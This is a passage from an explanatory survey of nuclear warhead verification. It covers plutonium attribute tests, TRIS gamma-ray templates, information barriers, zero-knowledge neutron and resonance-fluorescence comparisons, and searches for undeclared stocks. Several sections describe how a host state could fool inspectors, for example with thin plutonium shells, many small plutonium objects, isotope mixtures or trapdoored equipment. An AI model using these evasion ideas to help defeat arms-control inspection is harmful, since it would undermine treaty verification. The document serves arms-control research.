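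Plutonium absorbs its own gamma rays, which weakens this test. At 600 keV, a layer 2.4 millimetres thick absorbs half of them, so the detector mostly records gamma rays from near the surface. Göttsche and Kirchner caution that the result may be wrong if the composition varies with depth. A host could exploit this by putting a thin shell of weapon-grade plutonium around something else.

Measuring the plutonium's mass requires counting neutrons. Each spontaneous fission of plutonium-240 releases about two neutrons at once, and these can trigger further fissions that add more neutrons to the burst. If the plutonium has oxidised, it also produces single neutrons by a different reaction. Helium-filled tubes around the object record how often neutrons arrive singly, in pairs or in threes within a short window, typically 32 to 64 millionths of a second. Software can use these three rates to calculate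 the rate of spontaneous fission, the amount of multiplication and the contribution of oxide.

The rate of spontaneous fission gives the mass of plutonium-240. Dividing by its share of the metal gives the total. If the neutron count indicates 120 grams of plutonium-240, and the gamma rays indicate that it makes up 6 per cent of the plutonium, then:

120 g / 0.06 = 2,000 g of plutonium

Neutron counting works best on bare plutonium, because nearby materials change the count. In a simulation by Göttsche and Kirchner, a fibreboard-lined storage container raised the count from a 2-kilogram ball of plutonium by 33 per cent, mainly by slowing the neutrons to speeds at which the detector caught more of them. A fully assembled warhead is harder still to measure, because explosive and other materials surround the plutonium. *Simulating the Passive Neutron and Gamma Signatures of Containerized Nuclear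 Warheads* (2023) concludes that this kind of neutron count cannot be expected to give correct results for an assembled warhead.

Uranium is also hard to detect because its most useful gamma rays have an energy of only 186 keV, and a fraction of a millimetre of lead absorbs many of them. Inspectors would have to use a neutron source. In 2014, Göttsche and Kirchner considered reliable tests of uranium attributes to be at an early stage.

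### Why the thresholds are loose

Hosts have reason to set a mass threshold well below the true mass, both to keep the true figure secret and to prevent a genuine warhead from failing because shielding made it look lighter. Underestimation was severe in the Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS), which Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, built in 1999. TRADS estimated mass from gamma rays alone so that it could be portable and run on a battery. When its developers measured a solid ball containing 2,230 grams of plutonium-239, TRADS estimated 290 grams. Seager (2007), in *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)*, acknowledges that the threshold might have to be considerably lower than the actual mass.

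At least one project set the threshold at 500 grams. The United States has declassified the fact that every American plutonium pit, the core of the fission bomb inside a warhead, contains at least that much. It has also said that, hypothetically, 4 kilograms is enough for one nuclear explosive. A host with 4 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium could therefore make eight objects that passed the mass test:

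4,000 g / 500 g = 8 objects

All eight would also pass the isotopic test, since they would contain real weapon-grade metal. To pass tests for symmetry and oxide, the host would have to shape the pieces evenly and keep them clean, which should not be difficult for a country with a weapons plant. The host would give up some plutonium in this hoax, but much less than by dismantling eight warheads. Vavrek and colleagues point out that a list of attributes may also be incomplete, so an object could pass every test without being a warhead.

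### Comparing warheads with a template

In the template method, the machine compares each object with a stored measurement of a warhead that both sides trust, so nobody has to declare a mass or any other quantity. Yan and Glaser write that experts generally consider this method harder to cheat than the attribute method, and that it suits treaties covering many warheads of the same type. However, someone has to keep the secret measurement safe for years.

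The best-known example is Sandia's Trusted Radiation Identification System, or TRIS. It grew out of equipment that the Pantex plant has used since 1994 to check the identity of plutonium pits in closed containers. Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Trusted Radiation Identification System*, describe how it works:

1. The operator puts a tungsten shield in front of the detector and records the background.
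2. Software finds two gamma-ray peaks from thorium welding rods built into the equipment, and uses them to set the energy scale.
3. The operator removes the shield, and the detector records the trusted warhead's gamma rays. Software sorts them into broad energy groups and subtracts the background.
4. The processor signs the totals with a digital key and stores them on a small memory chip. These totals are the template.
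5. When the host presents another warhead, the operator repeats the measurement and the processor compares the new totals with the template.

The processor leaves two of the 16 energy groups that Seager lists out of the comparison, one because it is too sensitive to errors in the energy scale and the other because the isotope that produces it varies too much. It also allows for differences between warheads of the same type. The allowance is 1 per cent for the group with the main uranium-235 peak, 20 per cent for the group with a peak from americium, which varies in plutonium, and 30 per cent for the group with uranium-232, which varies between batches of uranium.

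The comparison uses a standard statistic called reduced chi-square:

χ² = (1/n) × Σ (mᵢ − tᵢ)² / σᵢ²

Here mᵢ is the new total in group i, tᵢ is the template's total for that group, σᵢ is the difference normally caused by chance and natural variation, and n is roughly the number of groups compared. If two warheads differ only by normal variation, the result is about 1. TRIS accepts anything below 4, so the differences can average about twice their normal size.

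For example, suppose the template has 10,000 counts in a group with a 1 per cent allowance, and the new object has 10,300. Counting statistics and the allowance give a normal difference of about 174 counts, so this group contributes (300 / 174)², or about 3. If every group looked like this, the object would pass. With 10,400 counts in every group, the result would be about 5 and the object would fail.

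The digital key prevents either side from replacing the template later. The host and the inspector each supply a secret random number, and the processor combines them to make the key. The processor erases the key when the power goes off, so neither side can sign a new template alone. The signature proves that nobody has changed the totals since the first measurement, but not that the first object was a warhead.

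### Where the first warhead comes from

Specialists call the trusted object the "golden warhead" or "golden copy". If it is a hoax, every matching hoax will pass and every real warhead will probably fail. The usual proposal is to take it from a deployed missile. According to *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017), inspectors could arrive at a missile base by surprise and choose one of these warheads at random. A country relies on its deployed warheads to deter an attack, so it would be foolish to put fakes on its missiles.

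The argument is good for warheads on missiles, as long as inspectors keep the chosen warhead in sight from the silo to the detector. It is weaker for types kept only in storage, such as Russia's short-range weapons, because inspectors could not choose one from a deployed missile and the host could fill a bunker with fakes in advance. Inspectors could still choose at random from the declared stock, as Yan and Glaser suggest, but that would help only if most of the stock were real. The template method is therefore hardest to start for the weapons that earlier treaties left out entirely.

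### Inside an information barrier

Both methods collect secret data, so both need an information barrier between the measurement and the people who see the result. In TRIS, the detector sends its data to a processor with two halves. The "red" half records and analyses the gamma rays, while the "black" half handles the keypad and a four-line display. A thick steel plate between them blocks radio signals, and they communicate with pulses of light through pinholes in the plate. During a measurement, they can exchange only whole numbers that stand for fixed messages, so the black half may receive the number for "confirmed" but never a spectrum.

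A welded stainless steel case surrounds both halves. The metal in a weld forms a random crystal pattern as it cools, and a scanner can read this pattern in about ten minutes to confirm that nobody has swapped the case. To test the scanner, Sandia drilled holes in a canister, some only 1.6 millimetres wide, and plugged or welded them shut. Seager reports that comparing scans can reveal holes invisible to the eye. Circuit boards at each end of the case carry fine electrical tracks, which the processor checks for breaks when it starts. Other barriers shut down automatically if someone opens a door or tampers with the system during a measurement, and the data disappear because they are only in temporary memory.

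According to *Information barriers and authentication* (2001), a paper from Los Alamos, the host must know that no secret can get out of such a device, and the inspector must know that the displayed result is true. These needs conflict because each side would most trust equipment it had built itself. Under the INF Treaty and START I, inspectors brought their own radiation detectors. But Seager and colleagues decided that protecting secrets mattered more for warhead measurements, so the host should supply the equipment.

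The inspector then has to worry about a trapdoor, a hidden instruction that makes the machine pass a hoax. An unusual sequence of key presses could trigger it, and so could a signal from outside, much as the staff in Field Test 34 altered a spectrometer by remote control. If the inspector supplied the equipment, the host would have to worry that it secretly recorded the spectrum or leaked it through a radio signal or a change in the power supply.

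Measures that reassure one side often worry the other. An inspector who gets a strange result will want to open the machine immediately, while it may still contain secrets. If the host keeps the machine between inspections to protect those secrets, the host also has time to alter it. An automatic shutdown protects the data, but a host could trigger one on purpose if it expected a hoax to fail. The parties would therefore need a rule about repeating interrupted tests.

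Pass or fail results can also reveal a secret if the inspector can choose a new threshold after each test. An inspector who knew that a warhead's mass was between 0 and 4 kilograms could test it against a threshold of 2 kilograms, then 1 or 3 depending on the result, and keep halving the range until ten tests had narrowed it to about 4 grams. The parties therefore have to fix the thresholds in advance.

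TRIS lets the inspector check the system's software without reading any secrets. The inspector types in a number, which the processor uses to compute a digest of its software. The result must match the digest from an identical processor that the inspector trusts. This would catch a simple substitution. But because the processor computes the digest itself, chips altered by the host could in principle return the right digest while running different instructions.

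Designers have tried several other ways to win the inspector's trust. Between 2005 and 2008, an American team built an attribute system from ordinary commercial parts, using what Yan and Glaser call "blind-buying and random selection". The idea is that nobody can plant a trapdoor in a part without knowing where it will end up. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) describes a machine that uses a processor from the 1970s and stores the template on a punched card. An old chip is much simpler to examine than a modern one, and its makers could not have planned to cheat a warhead inspection decades later. The machine displays a digest of the card before each test, so the inspector can confirm that the host has not changed it. If the host later agrees to reveal part of the template, it can cover the card with a mask that has holes over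 that part.

They tested their system on a 4.5-kilogram plutonium ball at an American government site. Each measurement took two to three minutes and sorted the gamma rays into only 12 energy groups. In 100 repeated measurements, the ball matched its template every time. This showed that the device was consistent, but they did not test it on any hoaxes.

*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) notes that a barrier shifts the problem of verification from the warhead to the barrier itself. Glaser and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody had authenticated such a barrier. Some physicists therefore prefer methods that never record the secret information.

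### Joint trials

In the most realistic demonstration before foreign officials, at Los Alamos in August 2000, American scientists showed a Russian delegation an attribute system that could test all six plutonium properties. To pass, an object had to contain more than 500 grams of plutonium, for example. To test symmetry, the system compared neutron counts from eight sides of the object and failed it if any count differed from the average by more than 15 per cent.

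The scientists first left the barrier open so the visitors could see how the system treated two unclassified objects: an uneven stack of plutonium plates with a high share of plutonium-240, and 1.5 kilograms of plutonium oxide. Then they closed the barrier and measured a real nuclear weapon component. The display showed only yes or no answers, and the component passed all six tests. The Russians chose the oxide for a second measurement with the barrier closed, to check that the system gave consistent answers when nobody could see the data. Finally, the scientists showed that the system shut down if someone tried to break through the barrier.

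The demonstration met the host's need but not the inspector's. American security officials were satisfied enough to let the machine measure a classified object in front of Russians. However, Glaser and colleagues note that the visitors could not authenticate the barrier. They could inspect the equipment closely afterwards and question the experts, but they had to trust the Americans that the hidden object was a weapon component and that the test was not rigged.

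Under the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency sought a way for the agency to inspect plutonium that the two countries no longer needed for weapons, even while it was still in secret shapes. Russian weapons scientists designed a system called AVNG with help from two American laboratories. It tested for the presence of plutonium, a mass above 2 kilograms and an isotopic ratio below 0.1. The mass threshold was four times as high as the one at Los Alamos, so a hoax would have required more plutonium.

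The initiative ended in 2002, before AVNG was ready. Russia and the United States finished it under another agreement and demonstrated it at Sarov, in Russia, in June 2009. The developers tested it on plutonium reference samples of several kilograms, with the barrier both open and closed. Their work showed that the two countries' laboratories could build a barrier together.

Britain and Norway began a joint project in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons and has promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire them, so its inspectors could not be allowed to see a warhead design, even by accident. The two teams designed the barrier together so that each side could understand and check the whole device. It used a commercial germanium detector to confirm that plutonium was present and to compare its isotopic ratio with a declared limit. For their exercises, the teams used a mock bomb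 called Odin, which contained two common radioactive sources, cobalt-60 and sodium-22, in place of plutonium. This let them work openly and test the procedures, but it could not show how well the barrier would handle a real warhead.

China has also worked on the problem by itself. Yan and Glaser report that one of its weapons institutes completed a system in 2011 that tests the same six plutonium properties as the Los Alamos system.

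### Hoaxes in simulation

The trials mostly tested whether a barrier worked with objects that weren't designed to deceive it. In *Uniqueness, Reproducibility and Discrimination of Nuclear Warhead Gamma Signatures*, Fichtlscherer and Kütt (2024) simulated the gamma rays from several warhead models and then looked for hoaxes that could deceive three systems: TRIS, the Princeton device with a 1970s processor that Glaser and colleagues used, and an earlier Princeton device. They tried reactor-grade plutonium, mixtures of gamma-emitting isotopes, and neutron sources combined with radioactive isotopes.

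They found that many of the warhead signatures were not unique and might be open to imitation. A mixture of isotopes would be a particularly attractive hoax because it would need no weapon plutonium. Broad energy groups make imitation easier. A detailed spectrum has hundreds or thousands of points to match, but the newer Princeton device compares only 12 totals. Each isotope adds to those totals in a known pattern, so a computer can search for a mixture whose totals are all close enough to the warhead's.

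Systems with few energy groups also had trouble with warheads of different ages. As plutonium ages, a small part of it turns into americium-241, which changes the gamma rays it emits. If inspectors make a template from a new warhead, a genuine one that has spent decades in storage may not match it. They can allow for a larger difference, as TRIS does for its americium group, but this also makes it easier for a hoax to pass.

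Fichtlscherer and Kütt are continuing this work with Emma Lucke. In their abstract for a 2026 conference in Erlangen, published in the German Physical Society's programme (DPG's *AGA 8*, 2026), they describe the earlier result more strongly, writing that mixtures of shielded isotopes can produce gamma rays "indistinguishable from those of actual nuclear warheads". They now want to search all suitable long-lived isotopes and a wider range of warhead models, and find out whether shielding makes a hoax more effective.

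These are computer models, and a convincing hoax would be harder to build than to simulate. Glaser and colleagues had already warned in 2020 that defeating passive detectors is harder than it might appear. They proposed checking every object with the quick gamma-ray match, then choosing some at random for more demanding measurements. A mixture of isotopes that passed TRIS might still fail when inspectors fired neutrons at it, because it would contain no plutonium or uranium to split.

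## How to compare two warheads without recording the secret

An information barrier hides a secret that a machine has already recorded. Since 2012 several groups of physicists have worked on inspections in which no machine records the secret. They borrowed the zero-knowledge proof, the cryptographic tool behind the warhead passports described earlier. Computer scientists introduced these proofs in the 1980s for digital data (Philippe, Barak and Glaser 2015), so the physicists had to find a way to run them with neutrons.

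*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, a 2012 conference paper by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, explains the idea with marbles. Alice has two small bags and wants to show Bob that they hold the same number of marbles, without telling him the number. She privately prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob chooses nine of the pairs, counts the marbles and finds that each pair matches. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair, and Bob counts both. If the totals are equal, the bags held the same number. Bob learns almost nothing about what that number was, because he didn't know how many marbles were already in the buckets.

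If the bags differ, Alice can rig one pair of buckets to make up the difference. But there is only a one in ten chance that Bob will leave that pair until last, and otherwise he will find it.

### Filling every detector to the same total

To take a neutron picture of a warhead, an operator places it between a neutron source and a bank of detectors. Thick or dense parts stop more neutrons, so the detector counts form an image, much like an X-ray, that would reveal the design. The 2012 paper proposed starting two banks of detectors at identical random values and comparing them afterwards, but this needed a special detector that had not been built. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a simpler method. The host knows the image of its own warhead, so before the inspection it preloads the detectors with the complement of that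 image. In each detector, the preloaded count plus the count from a genuine warhead should equal an agreed total.

Suppose the agreed total is 5,000 counts per detector, and a genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons to give one detector 3,200 counts. The host preloads that detector with 1,800. Another detector, behind a thinner part of the warhead, would receive 4,100 counts, so the host preloads it with 900. After the measurement, every detector reads about 5,000, so the image is blank.

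The readings are not exactly 5,000 because neutrons arrive at random. When the average count is N, the typical spread is the square root of N, so here it is:

√5,000 ≈ 71

If a fake warhead lets 3,600 counts through to the first detector, the reading will be 5,400, which is 400 too many. That excess is more than five times the normal spread.

The preload must be random too. If the host put in exactly 1,800 counts each time, only the 3,200 from the warhead would vary, and the spread would be √3,200, or about 57. Behind the thinner part it would be √4,100, or about 64. An inspector who saw enough repeated readings could square these spreads and recover the secret image from the noise. When the preload is also random, with an average of 1,800, its variance adds to the warhead's:

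1,800 + 3,200 = 5,000

The preloaded counts and the counts from the inspection add up to 5,000 at every detector, apart from random noise, whatever the warhead looks like. The host gets this noise without extra effort if it preloads the detectors by exposing them to a neutron source. An inspector could then have generated the same kind of numbers on a computer, so the inspection reveals nothing about the design.

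### Why the inspector chooses

A host can easily cheat the test described so far by preloading the detectors with the complement of the hoax, which is 1,400 counts instead of the 1,800 a genuine warhead would need. The hoax then gives 1,400 + 3,600 = 5,000 and passes.

To prevent this, the host must prepare two sets of detectors before the inspector decides which set goes with the trusted reference warhead and which with the object under test. A host with a hoax will tailor one set to each object. If the inspector pairs them as the host hopes, the detectors read 5,000 for both objects, but if the inspector swaps them, they read 4,600 for the reference and 5,400 for the hoax. The host has a one in two chance of going undetected in the first round, and each further round with fresh preloads halves that chance. After five rounds it is 1 in 32, or about 3 per cent.

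Testing several objects together also helps. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, calculate the highest chance that a cheating host can pass one round with n objects, including the reference:

P = 1/n + β × (1 − 1/n)

Here β is the highest chance that an object with the wrong preload passes by luck. With ten objects and a β of 10 per cent, the host's chance is 19 per cent.

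A panel at Sandia National Laboratories, the home of TRIS, reviewed the proposal and thought this late choice was one of its best features. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, points out that it would work with almost any detector. The late choice gives inspectors some control without showing them any data, even if the host owns the equipment and runs the measurement.

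### Cubes under a hood

Philippe and three colleagues at Princeton and Yale tested the method with bubble detectors. Each detector is a glass tube of gel containing thousands of liquid droplets, about a tenth of a millimetre wide and heated past the liquid's normal boiling point. A fast neutron can make a droplet boil into a bubble that anyone can count. The tube contains no electronics that either side could rig. The bubbles stay in the gel between exposures, so a host can preload the tube with them. About ten minutes under high pressure turns them back into droplets.

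The team arranged aluminium and steel cubes, each about 5 centimetres wide, under an aluminium hood in place of warheads. A generator fired 14 million electronvolt (MeV) neutrons through the cubes at a row of seven tubes. The team made ten exposures of about four minutes each and added up the results, aiming for a total of 1,191 bubbles per tube. It kept each exposure short because too many bubbles would hide one another in the photographs.

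For each object, Philippe and colleagues calculated a mismatch score like the one in TRIS, but added the results from the seven tubes instead of averaging them. A genuine object should score about 7.

| Object under the hood | Mismatch score | Chance that a genuine object scores this high |
|---|---|---|
| Same cubes as the reference | 6.6 | 47% |
| Pattern reversed from left to right | 453 | less than one in a million billion |
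| One steel cube added or removed | 133 and 88 | less than one in a million billion |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 17.9 | 1.3% |

The last hoax was a borderline case. If the parties rejected every score with less than a 5 per cent chance of coming from a genuine object, they would catch the hoax, but they would also fail one genuine object in 20. With a 1 per cent limit, it would pass. By the same statistics, enough neutrons to produce four times as many bubbles would raise the hoax's expected score to about 50, which chance could not explain, but each object would need nearly three hours of exposure.

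The readings from the genuine object showed no trace of the cubes, but they varied more than they ideally should, because the team spent no longer measuring the reference and calibrating the tubes than it spent on each test. A real host would have to measure its reference for much longer, because any error in that measurement goes into every preload and could become noticeable over many inspections.

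The experiment used one viewing angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material. It showed that the arithmetic works with real detectors, but not how well the method would detect a carefully made hoax.

### Telling isotopes apart

Vavrek and colleagues point out that measurements with neutrons this fast cannot distinguish isotopes, and sometimes cannot distinguish elements, so a host might substitute a well-chosen cheaper material. Glaser and Goldston presented a possible remedy in a 2015 talk at Los Alamos, *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*. They simulated slower neutrons, of about 0.3 MeV, striking a plutonium ball 8 centimetres across. The detectors counted only neutrons above 0.5 MeV, which excluded those from the source but included the faster ones from fission. Slow neutrons split plutonium-239 much more readily than plutonium-240, and the simulated count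 changed when the share of plutonium-239 fell from 93.7 to 81.2 per cent.

Vavrek and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used a different effect, called nuclear resonance fluorescence. A nucleus absorbs gamma rays of a few very precise energies, which differ from one isotope to another, and then emits gamma rays itself. The method has four steps:

1. An accelerator produces a beam of high-energy X-rays covering a wide range of energies, which passes through the warhead.
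2. Each isotope in the warhead removes some of the X-rays at its own special energies.
3. The rest of the beam hits a plate that the group calls an encryption foil. It contains the same isotopes as the warhead, in amounts that only the host knows.
4. Shielded detectors that can see the foil but not the warhead record the gamma rays from the foil. The more of an isotope the warhead contains, the weaker that isotope's signal from the foil.

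In simplified form, the strength of the signal is:

R = k × e^(−μD) × f(X)

D is the amount of the isotope in the warhead, and X is the amount in the foil. The constants k and μ describe the beam and how strongly the isotope absorbs it, and f(X) is the foil's response. The inspector sees the signal R but does not know X, so one measurement cannot reveal D. But if the host uses the same foil for the reference and the test object, equal signals mean that both contain the same amount of the isotope.

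The group put plates of depleted uranium 3.2 millimetres thick between layers of plastic, which stood in for explosive. In the hoaxes, lead of almost exactly the same weight replaced some or all of the uranium. An ordinary X-ray would probably have missed the change. The uranium signal from hoaxes with no uranium differed from the reference by 7.9 times the normal uncertainty in one test and 9.8 times in another. When the reference contained twice as much uranium, the difference was 10.7 times the uncertainty for a hoax with all the uranium replaced and 4.6 times for one with half replaced. When the group measured the genuine object again the next day, it differed by only 1.7 times, mostly because the beam had changed slightly.

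An alarm threshold of three times the uncertainty would have caught all four hoaxes and cleared the genuine object. A threshold of five times the uncertainty would almost never fail a genuine warhead, but it would have missed the half-lead hoax.

Each measurement took about an hour, but real warheads would take longer because they are much thicker and the signals from uranium-235 and plutonium-239 are two to five times weaker than those in the experiment. The group calculated times for the hypothetical warheads that Fetter and colleagues had used to study detection ranges. The hardest to measure, which has a plutonium core and a depleted-uranium tamper, would take about 18 months with the equipment at MIT. A purpose-built facility costing about $5 million, with a beam 200 times stronger and 30 detectors instead of three, would reduce that to about five hours. The uranium warhead with the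 same tamper would take 15 to 20 minutes.

Those times look manageable for dismantlement. The top estimate for Russia is 200 warheads dismantled a year. If all of them were the hardest kind to measure, measuring each from three angles, to catch hoaxes with the right material in the wrong shape, would take 3,000 hours, or about four months of continuous work. This total includes only time in the beam and assumes crude lead hoaxes. The accelerator also couldn't be used for a surprise count in a bunker, because the host would have to bring the warheads to it.

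The latest version of the MIT approach uses much smaller equipment. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, fired pulses of neutrons through uranium plates at a detector 2 metres away. Slower neutrons arrive later, so arrival time gives their energy. Uranium-235 strongly absorbs neutrons that arrive about 56 millionths of a second after the pulse. The device counts neutrons only around that time and during a later period when uranium absorbs little, and inspectors compare the two counts. The ratio was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, a difference of six times the uncertainty. A uranium foil of undisclosed thickness stayed in the beam to mask the true amounts.

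The electronics consist of about 500 ordinary parts, such as resistors and single transistors, each large enough to X-ray or cut open. Only 15 of them carry the raw signal, and a row of lights displays the count. The inspectors could supply ten copies of the device and let the host take eight apart. If the inspectors had rigged two of the ten, the chance that the host would leave those two intact would be 1 in 45.

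This avoids the problem of checking a modern chip. But Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still tamper with simple parts. They also have not worked out how to check the detector, cables and neutron generator. The generator's output varied by more than 15 per cent on one day, and the main result uses only the two days when it was steady. They have not yet tested plutonium or a hoax with the wrong shape. Interest in the problem extends beyond American laboratories, and they cite a 2025 study from the China Institute of Atomic Energy that combines a zero-knowledge protocol with deep learning.

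### Masking a TRIS template

In *Physical Encryption of Sensitive Gamma-Ray Templates* (2019), Michael Hamel of Sandia suggests adding similar protection to TRIS and its gamma-ray templates. The host places a secret mixture of radioactive isotopes near the warhead and a closed box of unknown material in front of the detector. TRIS records the combined spectrum, so someone who stole the template would not have the warhead's own spectrum. The host uses the same mixture and box for every later comparison.

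TRIS must never measure the mixture alone, because someone could subtract that measurement from the template. The host therefore sets up the warhead, the mixture and the box before anyone brings TRIS into the room. The inspector needs protection too, since a very strong mixture would mask the warhead and let any object pass. Hamel suggests that the parties agree on a maximum size for the box and a maximum strength for the mixture, which the inspector can check with a simple Geiger counter. Both items stay under seal between inspections.

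Radioactive decay limits how long the mask can be used. An isotope with a half-life of five years loses 13 per cent of its strength in one year, while TRIS allows a natural variation of only 1 per cent in its main uranium-235 group. The host would need long-lived isotopes or a way to correct for decay. The mask also doesn't help detect the hoaxes that Fichtlscherer and Kütt found in simulation, because it adds the same counts to the genuine warhead and the hoax. The difference between them stays the same while the background noise grows. In 2019 Hamel had not yet studied whether the idea would work in practice.

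### How much an inspector could learn

These methods protect the design to different degrees. Vavrek and colleagues say theirs is not zero-knowledge, because the inspector sees a full spectrum from the foil. The spectrum contains several uranium peaks, and with enough of them an inspector might be able to solve for both the foil and the warhead. To prevent this, the group proposes adding secret plates of warhead material to the beam, so that an inspector could work out only an upper limit. They left these plates out of the experiment to keep the beam strong.

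In *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols*, Ruaridh Macdonald and Scott Kemp propose a common measure for such leaks. They compare the probability that the inspector gave to the true design before and after the measurement:

learning = log₂(probability after / probability before)

Suppose an inspector thinks a warhead's plutonium mass is equally likely to be any of eight values, so the true value starts with a probability of 1/8. If a measurement raises that probability to 1/4, the inspector has gained one bit of information. If a misleading result lowers it to 1/16, the inspector has lost one bit.

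An inspector's learning, averaged over many measurements, has two parts. "Natural" learning depends only on how closely the data follow the design, and the host can calculate it. "Corrective" learning depends on how wrong the inspector was at the start, which the host can only guess. The host can therefore calculate the least an inspector will learn on average, but there is no general upper limit. The inspector learns more from repeated measurements, though each one usually adds less than the one before.

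For a perfect preload, both parts are zero, because a genuine warhead of any design gives the same blank result, which the inspector already expects. In practice, the protection depends on the measurement going as planned. Marleau and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the neutron source fails to run. Each detector then shows only its preload, which gives the inspector a complete negative of the warhead.

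Smaller errors reveal the same thing more slowly. If the source delivers 10 per cent too few neutrons, the detector from the earlier example reads 1,800 + 2,880 = 4,680, and the missing 320 counts are a tenth of the secret 3,200. A 1 per cent error leaves a shortfall of only 32 counts, too small to notice next to a normal spread of 71. But averaging 100 inspections with the same error reduces the uncertainty to about 7, which makes the shortfall clear. A warhead slightly out of place causes a similar problem, because its edges begin to show.

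A failed test can also reveal information about the genuine warhead when the host is cheating. In the MIT method, the foil's effect cancels when the inspector divides one signal by the other. If the hoax contains no uranium, the ratio shows how much the genuine warhead contains. Philippe and colleagues see this kind of leak as a possible deterrent to cheating, though an honest host with a faulty generator would also risk exposing its secrets.

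Glaser and Goldston suggest letting the host look at the results first. To prevent changes to the readings, the parties photograph the detectors but do not develop the film. The host then checks in private that the readings are blank. After that, the inspector reads the detectors and compares them with the photographs. This would protect an honest host from accidents, but a host whose hoax had failed could also claim an accident and refuse to release the results.

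### The trusted warhead

The published experiments used metal cubes, lead and uranium plates because universities cannot obtain warheads. Vavrek and colleagues say that weapons laboratories would have to assess any method before a treaty could use it. Kowitt and colleagues note that no country has yet tried to verify the dismantlement of another's warheads under an arms control agreement. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* says that physical zero-knowledge methods often need specialised hardware and give only limited, one-time measurements. Marleau and colleagues expected each measurement to take from tens of minutes to hours, and thought that many more than a few dozen per object would not be feasible. Inspectors could therefore run far fewer rounds than a digital proof, which can be repeated thousands of times to remove doubt.

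All of these comparisons also need a golden warhead. TRIS needs one only once, to make the template, but Marleau and colleagues point out that the preload method needs it at every session, because the inspector must be free to swap the detectors between it and the test object. This is harder to arrange, since the two governments would have to keep a live nuclear weapon under joint guard or seal between sessions, possibly for years.

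In 2013, Princeton University described an alternative that does not depend on a single reference warhead. Inspectors would measure a large group of warheads, including some they had picked from deployed missiles. At least some of the warheads from missiles should be real, so if the whole group matches, all of it is real. Like choosing a golden warhead from a missile, this method would not help with types kept only in storage, such as Russia's short-range weapons.

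## How to look for warheads that were never declared

Tags, templates and neutron beams apply to objects the owner has shown to an inspector. Like random visits to listed bunkers, they can help show that a declaration is correct, but not that it is complete.

The simplest way to cheat is to move some warheads to a secret site before the declaration, then claim that they never existed or were dismantled long ago. The National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) examines how such warheads might be found. Ordinary warhead bunkers stand out in satellite photographs, so a cheating government would probably choose something like a warehouse in an industrial complex. A building the size of a house could hold hundreds of warheads. The warheads would need new batteries and tritium, a radioactive gas that decays over the years, but a small crew could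 bring these in a commercial van. The study judged that satellites and other remote sensors would probably not find such a store, so inspectors would have to rely mostly on indirect evidence.

### Checking the books

A plant that assembles warheads keeps records of them. For each type, the records should satisfy a simple equation:

assembled − dismantled − exploded in tests = current stock

Suppose a plant assembled 3,000 warheads of one type, dismantled 1,800 and sent 10 to be tested. That should leave 1,190. A government that wants to hide 100 of them has to declare 1,090 and falsify the records to match.

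Forensic laboratories can detect recent changes to paper records. Auditors can look for odd patterns, such as records showing that a plant dismantled the same number of warheads every month. Old satellite photographs may show trucks leaving a plant in a year when its books record little activity. But some original records no longer exist, and electronic ones may be impossible to authenticate.

Auditors can also check a country's stock of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which Fetter points out sets an upper limit on the number of warheads it can build. In the National Research Council's example, an enrichment plant turns 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium into 4 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium and 996 kilograms of depleted uranium. Of the 7.1 kilograms of uranium-235 in the natural uranium, 3.6 end up in the weapon-grade uranium and 3.5 in the depleted uranium. If the records show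 enough natural uranium to make 400 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, but only 300 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium are in stock, the owner has to explain the 100-kilogram difference.

South Africa gave inspectors a rare chance to try this on a whole weapons programme. It had built six weapons. It began dismantling them in 1990 and announced this in 1993. It gave the International Atomic Energy Agency a history of the programme and a list of the people involved, and let inspectors visit any relevant site. The inspectors used the enrichment plant's records to recalculate its output day by day. They found the plant's waste contained much more uranium-235 than the accounts showed, which helped to explain an apparent shortage of weapon-grade uranium.

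The agency found no evidence of missing weapons, but the uranium accounts were still uncertain by just under 25 kilograms, about 5 per cent of the declared stock. The agency treats 25 kilograms as enough for a country's first uranium weapon. So even with full cooperation, in what may have been the smallest and shortest programme ever to produce a weapon, it could not rule out undeclared material for roughly one more.

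### Evidence in old reactors and enrichment plants

Records are more convincing when physical evidence supports them. Researchers call the search for such evidence "nuclear archaeology", and the best-developed method uses graphite. Many reactors that made plutonium for weapons used graphite blocks to slow the neutrons, and these blocks stayed in place for the reactor's whole life. Some neutrons turned uranium into plutonium, and others turned traces of titanium in the graphite into heavier titanium isotopes.

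According to *Antineutrino reactor safeguards* (2013), analysts would take graphite samples from a few hundred points in the reactor and measure the ratios of titanium isotopes in them. Because they use only the ratios, they do not need to know how much titanium the graphite contained at the start. From these ratios they would map how many neutrons had passed through each part of the reactor, and then calculate the total plutonium it had made. A test at a British reactor was accurate to between 1 and 5 per cent.

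Thirteen graphite reactors made nearly all the Soviet Union's weapon plutonium, so sampling them would test any Russian declaration. The National Research Council thought the sampling would be fairly cheap. But by early 2005 nobody had funded even a joint experiment on one reactor, and Russia was planning to entomb them all, which would make them much harder to sample. The method also shows only how much plutonium a reactor made, not where it went.

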